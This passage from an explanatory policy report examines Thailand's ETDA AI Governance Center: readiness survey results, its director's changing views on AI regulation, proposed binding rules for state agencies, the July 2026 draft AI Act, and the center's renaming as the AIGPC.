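Google and SAP have a potential conflict of interest because they sell AI and rules on it affect their costs. The organizers do not discuss this in their accounts of these projects. A company can accurately teach officials how a model works and still give them the impression that the main danger is adopting AI too slowly. There is no evidence that any company has altered ETDA's guidelines, and excluding companies would deprive the center of knowledge it needs. ETDA could reduce the risk at little expense by publishing who pays for each program and inviting critics of the industry to teach on it.

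### Evidence of effect

At the launch, ETDA promised to survey how ready Thai organizations were for AI, and it did so in 2023 and 2024. For the second survey, ETDA and the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NECTEC's parent body) approached 3,758 public and private organizations in ten sectors.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that answered | 565 | 580 |
| Already using AI | 15.2% | 17.8% |
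| Planning to use AI | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| No current need for AI | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| Average readiness of AI users | 45.3% | 55.1% |

The increase in readiness is weak evidence that the center's work helped. Only about 15% of the organizations approached in 2024 replied, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The readiness scores cover only organizations already using AI, 86 in the first year and 103 in the second. The researchers also revised their indicators between the surveys, so part of the increase may come from the new questions. The published results do not separate organizations that had worked with the center from those that had not.

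Readiness is also modest. On the survey's scale, an organization that scores from 33% to 66% is "aware" of AI, and one that scores at least 67% is "ready". The average organization using AI in 2024 was therefore still in the "aware" group. Organizations that had not adopted AI were often unsure how to apply it or were waiting for their leaders to set a policy, according to Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms*. Training for executives could help with both problems.

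The survey result closest to the center's purpose is that only 16.5% of organizations had integrated AI ethics into their operations two years after the center opened (Bangkok Post, *Thailand in drive to promote AI ethics*, 2024). The survey slides show that this is a share of the 103 AI users, or about 17 organizations. Another 43.7% had begun to consider how to do it. The rest either did not know that Thailand had AI ethics principles or knew and had not applied them. These figures do not mean that the center's courses failed, since few of these organizations may have taken them.

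Results from later surveys do not appear to be public. Leea-Nguansuk's June 2025 article still gives 18% for adoption and 73% for organizations considering it, which match the 2024 results. In February 2026, PwC Thailand (2026) warned that many Thai organizations still lacked governance frameworks for AI. PwC has an interest in giving this warning because it sells advice on AI governance, but the warning is consistent with the survey.

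At the opening of AI Governance Week, the digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, cited more favorable results from the AGILE Index 2025, an international comparison of AI governance that ranked Thailand second for social acceptance of AI and fifth for inclusive development. A press release on the opening, published by ThaiPR.NET (2026), also lists Thailand as 11th for the effectiveness of governance and 17th for the governance environment. The minister took the ranks as a sign that Thai AI governance was moving from policy to practice.

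The ranks describe a whole country, where ministries, courts, companies and schools all affect how people use AI. Thailand could also move up because other countries had done worse. Social acceptance, where Thailand did best, seems to concern how people feel about AI, and people can welcome a technology even if it is poorly governed.

Attendance figures at least concern the center's own work. But a hospital manager who finished AiX counts once, whether the manager then rewrote the hospital's purchasing rules or changed nothing. Someone who came to three events may be counted three times.

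To measure its effect, the center would have to go back to its clients after six months or a year. It could ask whether they had put someone in charge of AI risks, or stopped or changed a system after an assessment, and compare them with similar organizations that had not taken part. ETDA does not seem to have published any such evaluation. The gap extends beyond the center. UNESCO's 2025 assessment of Thailand's readiness for AI, available from TDRI (2025), recommends developing a way to monitor and evaluate the national AI strategy. The school pilot would be an easy place to start because it involved only 100 teachers. ETDA could ask their schools how they have dealt with altered images since.

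## Chaichana's view of the center's role as Thailand moves toward binding rules

The center has so far had to persuade organizations to govern AI well. In June 2026, Chaichana announced a proposal to make its guidance compulsory for state agencies, and in July ETDA opened a consultation on a draft AI Act that would bind private companies too. Two and a half years earlier, he had warned against regulating AI too soon.

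### Chaichana's statements from 2022 to 2026

At the launch in 2022, Chaichana presented responsible AI as a way to make Thailand more competitive. In January 2024, at a seminar organized by the telecommunications company True Corporation, he admitted that Thai authorities had little experience of using or governing AI, according to The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). If they rushed to regulate at the wrong time, he said, "we may abort the technology before it is born." He said Thailand would therefore mainly watch the rules that developed countries were making.

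Chaichana said self-regulation was enough in some cases but others might need legislation, and the country would eventually need both. The clinic would help tell these cases apart by analyzing the risks of individual projects and setting indicators of their good and bad effects. If the risks were high, regulators would step in. This goes beyond advising, because a project that came to the clinic could end up in front of a regulator. ETDA does not seem to have published any of these analyses.

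By June 2026, Chaichana was talking mostly about implementation. In Thailand4's *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026), a press release from 17 June, he described governance as essential to trust and added that "the goal is not to constrain innovation". In his keynote on 29 June, he compared AI governance to traditional Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it. GovInsider reported him as saying that no single framework can work for all organizations, industries and countries because they face different risks.

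On 3 July, at the banking red-team challenge, he argued that governance on paper had to be backed by testing. *ETDA ส่งท้าย AIGW 2026 เปิดเวที “AI Red Teaming” ครั้งแรกของไทย* (2026), ETDA's press release on the event, also reports him as saying that governance cannot rely on any one mechanism and needs policy, standards, tools, trained people and cooperation between sectors.

Some of this is ETDA's general position, though the massage comparison seems to be Chaichana's own. A week before the keynote, the agency said in Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026) that AI governance was not a one-size-fits-all formula. Rojana Lamlert, the center's director, spoke for the agency there and said that the difficulty had shifted from understanding AI governance to carrying it out.

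### The risks he names

In 2024 Chaichana spoke about how AI could harm society as a whole. His main example was social media, where AI can create an "echo chamber" that shows people only opinions they already hold. He also said AI might disrupt the economy, create new social divides or affect national security.

His July 2026 list was more technical and matched the five dimensions of the banking challenge, from safety to reliability. A few days earlier, he had also described the case of the altered school photograph. The change fits the center's work, because a red team can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot leaks customer records but cannot test for an echo chamber that way.

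Chaichana does not appear to have discussed catastrophic risk or the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. The closest example is The Nation's account of his 2024 talk, which mentioned that some developers wanted to pause AI development while researchers studied its harms. ETDA's guideline for executives covers human control, but only of individual systems within an organization. His silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because the head of an agency for online transactions has little occasion to talk about catastrophe. It does suggest that these risks have not shaped the center's program.

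### Compulsory rules for state agencies

GovInsider, drawing on a Bangkok Post report, wrote that ETDA had proposed to start enforcing its AI governance guidelines in public agencies within months. Chaichana said that after approval, the voluntary guideline would become "a mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI".

He was probably referring to the 2023 guideline for executives. According to Tanaset (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, the National Digital Economy and Society Committee, chaired by the digital minister, approved that guideline on 29 June, the day of the keynote. If Chaichana meant this approval, ETDA has already cleared the main hurdle. But Tanaset, a policy specialist at a Thai government office for science and innovation, does not say that the committee made the guideline binding. ETDA does not seem to have announced a start date, a penalty or a body to check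 compliance, so it is safest to treat the rule as still a proposal.

If ETDA keeps the guideline's contents in binding rules, every agency that uses AI would have to apply its three pillars, from an oversight council to monitoring. But ETDA wrote the guideline as advice and lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so a ministry could formally comply while accepting risks that citizens would refuse. A binding version would need at least a few fixed duties, such as writing an assessment before launching a system and letting someone outside the agency read it.

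A rule for all state agencies also looks similar to the single framework that Chaichana had just said could not work, but it would be consistent with his view if it fixed the assessment steps and let the safeguards vary. A tax office with a chatbot and a hospital with screening software would then complete the same assessment but adopt different controls.

Starting with the state makes sense for someone who worries about stifling a new technology, because private developers can carry on as before. It also protects people where they have least choice, since someone who distrusts a bank's AI can switch banks but can't switch tax offices.

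### The draft AI Act and the center's place in it

The general law has progressed less steadily. Yoo (2024), in *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush*, describes two early attempts, a late-2022 draft royal decree on businesses that use AI and a draft AI Act that ETDA published in 2023. ETDA then issued draft principles in May 2025. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), ETDA explained that the earlier texts had followed the EU's model and needed to fit Thai conditions better.

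Under the principles, the AIGC would oversee the law's implementation, and Thailand would not set up another regulator. The center would also continue to do research, advise organizations and support pilot projects and sandboxes. Regulators in each industry would decide which uses of AI to prohibit or treat as high-risk, on the grounds that they knew their fields best. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* described the same division of labor. The central enforcement agency would coordinate these regulators and cover any area that none of them supervised. Together, the agency and the regulators could order a company to stop supplying or using a dangerous system.

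The full bill followed in July 2026. ETDA had scheduled a discussion of "Draft AI Regulation v.4" for 2 July, which probably explains why Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the release to that day. The formal consultation ran from 9 July to 14 August. The main provisions are:

- a ban on AI that manipulates people subliminally or causes broad, unfair discrimination;
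- duties for providers and users of high-risk systems, which a later royal decree would name;
- labels for some AI-generated content;
- strict liability, so that an injured person would not have to prove negligence;
- fines of 1 million to 5 million baht.

Among the provisions on the state's own use of AI, Tanaset lists ethical impact assessments and a public register of government AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026) notes that companies supplying AI to government agencies might also have to accept mandatory contract terms. These measures would show outsiders more of what an agency is doing than the executive guideline would. However, they need legislation, while the proposal for state agencies appears to be moving separately and faster.

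It is less clear whether the center keeps its oversight role. Tanaset says that ETDA would have the power to order corrections and to suspend or block a system. Tilleke & Gibbins refer only to "the regulator" and describe narrower powers. It could order a company to fix inadequate measures, but would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend a service. There would also be a national AI committee, which Tanaset calls new, whereas Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) says that the bill would designate an existing committee. None of these summaries mentions the AIGC. The most likely reading is that oversight has moved from the center to its parent agency, although ETDA could still hand the daily work back.

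Lawyers and researchers do not appear to have objected publicly to the 2025 plan for one unit to both advise and oversee organizations, but it carries risks. A hospital has to describe what has gone wrong to get useful advice, and it may keep quiet if the adviser could later help to punish it. The center might also hesitate to condemn a system that its own experts had approved. Combining the roles could also help the center, because people who advise hospitals soon learn which rules are unworkable.

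The 2025 principles dealt with part of this problem. Companies that acted in good faith in a sandbox would not face penalties for harm during the trial, although they would still owe damages to anyone they injured. Tilleke & Gibbins do not mention similar protection for organizations that only ask for advice. Moving enforcement to another part of ETDA would help, provided that the center did not share what its clients had told it in confidence.

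### Whether Chaichana changed his mind

Chaichana said in 2024 that Thailand would need both self-regulation and laws, so a binding rule in 2026 does not contradict him. ETDA had already published a draft AI Act in 2023, before he warned against haste, so its record does not clearly show that it always planned to start with guidance and move on to rules.

Sak Segkhoonthod's statements changed more sharply. In November 2024 he told Yoo that a law was "four or five years" away. Generative AI had turned out to be more useful than Thai officials expected, and companies such as Microsoft and Huawei were planning large data centers in the country. Six months later ETDA was consulting on new principles. By June 2025 Sak was saying Thailand needed a law, and ETDA planned to send the draft to the cabinet by the end of July, according to *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025).

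ETDA drafted a law, put it aside and took it up again. Chaichana's warning came shortly before the pause and seems more like an early sign of it than a step in a long-term plan. His general view has stayed much the same, partly because it is broad enough to fit either policy. His judgment of when to act did change, and he does not seem to have explained publicly why 2026 was the right time.

Sak's 2024 forecast of a law in 2028 or 2029 may still prove accurate. The Tech for Good Institute's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Thailand* (2026), a report on a March 2026 roundtable, expected a law within two to three years, which gives the same dates. Post Today still described the law as a draft in November 2026.

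### The case for waiting and the case for a law

Chaichana argued that Thailand should wait because officials did not yet understand what they would be regulating. Participants in a Bangkok discussion convened by AI Singapore, a research program, had a related fear that Thailand would copy European rules, as they thought it had largely done with its data protection law. Orlowski's *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports one participant's complaint that Thailand was regulating like a rich country before it had become one. Rules that a large European company can afford to follow might stop a small Thai company from using AI at all.

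Existing law also covers some of these issues. At the 2024 seminar, Montri Stapornkul, True's head of personal data protection, pointed to the Personal Data Protection Act, the telecommunications regulator's privacy rules and his company's AI ethics charter. True has an interest in this view, since a new law would add to its obligations. In Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026), Potchara Naripthaphan similarly proposed that Thailand set standards according to risk and use its current laws first, rather than rush into a strict AI law. He also wanted the state to tie investment incentives to skills and added value within the country.

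But relying on existing laws also creates problems for business. A single AI project may fall under separate rules on data, consumers, cybersecurity and intellectual property, plus those of its own industry. Participants in the March 2026 roundtable said the overlap and uncertainty could slow responsible companies. The participants included a lawyer from Chulalongkorn University, the head of a trade association for digital platforms, and Saliltorn Thongmeensuk of TDRI, who is also one of the center's fellows. The group recommended a framework of general principles, guidelines for each sector, and risk categories that the government would work out with industry and civil society.

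Jittat Fakcharoenphol, a computer scientist at Kasetsart University, made a more technical case for clarity at the 2024 seminar. He said a rule against "bias" means little until its drafters define the word, and researchers have many definitions. A bank could approve men and women for loans at the same rate and still reject a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men. Whether that bank is biased depends on the definition. A voluntary guideline needs a definition too, so waiting for a law does not avoid the problem.

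A law could also settle who pays when AI causes harm. According to The Active's *สร้างระบบนิเวศ AI ที่เคารพสิทธิมนุษยชน* (2026), a human rights assembly discussed the draft Act in August 2026 as a way to assess risks and identify who is responsible. Strict liability would help a patient who cannot find out why a program missed a disease. The patient may have more to prove under the existing laws that Sak has pointed to.

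The case for a law is stronger than the case for this bill. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2026 that the bill leaves many of the main duties to future decrees and guidance. Companies could therefore wait years for Parliament to pass it and still not know whether their systems count as high-risk. The government can update a decree more easily than an Act, but relying on decrees postpones much of the clarity that businesses asked for.

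Participants in the AI Singapore discussion doubted that Thailand had the capacity, or always the will, to enforce AI rules against technology companies with more resources than many governments. The bill's highest fine, 5 million baht (roughly US$150,000), would hurt a small Thai clinic far more than a global AI company. Suspension and strict liability are more serious threats to a large company, but both need officials or courts that can investigate how an AI system failed. Somebody has to train those people before the law takes effect, which is perhaps the best argument for the center's slower work.

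### From the AIGC to the AIGPC

The AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) has had several beginnings. The headline of ETDA's *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional AI Ethics Leader* (2025) announced the center's "official launch" at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok in June 2025. The body of the release says that Thailand and UNESCO had agreed to make the center a key regional partner for training, certification and shared knowledge across Asia and the Pacific.

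A year later, ETDA was still calling the AIGPC a plan. On 29 June 2026 Chaichana announced that the AIGC would make the transition, and Tanaset dates the formal change to that week. ETDA's own press release of 3 July nevertheless went on using the old name. By 18 November, Post Today reported that ETDA had established the AIGPC, with four main tasks:

- develop guidelines and tools for AI governance and ethics that suit Thailand and match international standards;
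- monitor and analyze AI risks and laws;
- train staff in public and private organizations;
- advise organizations that want to set up AI governance.

Most of this continues the center's original missions. The main addition is monitoring, and the network of experts no longer has its own heading. Certification is not listed separately either, though it could be part of training. Enforcement also isn't listed separately, which supports the view that ETDA now sees the center as an adviser and would have another part of the agency oversee the law.

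The larger change is the regional ambition. The digital minister said in June 2026 that Thailand should help set the direction of AI governance in its region, not only receive guidance from abroad, according to ThaiPR.NET's press release on the opening of AI Governance Week. Rojana called the AIGPC a major step toward making Thailand a regional hub. ETDA says the center will help neighboring countries adapt AI governance to their own laws, infrastructure and risks.

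To support this role, ETDA wants the AIGPC to become a UNESCO Category 2 Center, an institution that is legally separate from UNESCO but formally associated with it. The process includes feasibility studies, committee reviews and an evaluation by UNESCO, and ETDA expects it to last until early 2028. The status would probably bring the center more foreign partners and attention, but no power over companies. It would also come too late to help meet the government's goal of making Thailand an AI hub for Southeast Asia by 2027.

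Chaichana was still ETDA's director in July 2026, and ETDA does not seem to have announced a successor since. If he started a second four-year term in July 2024, it would end a few months after the date ETDA has given for the UNESCO process.
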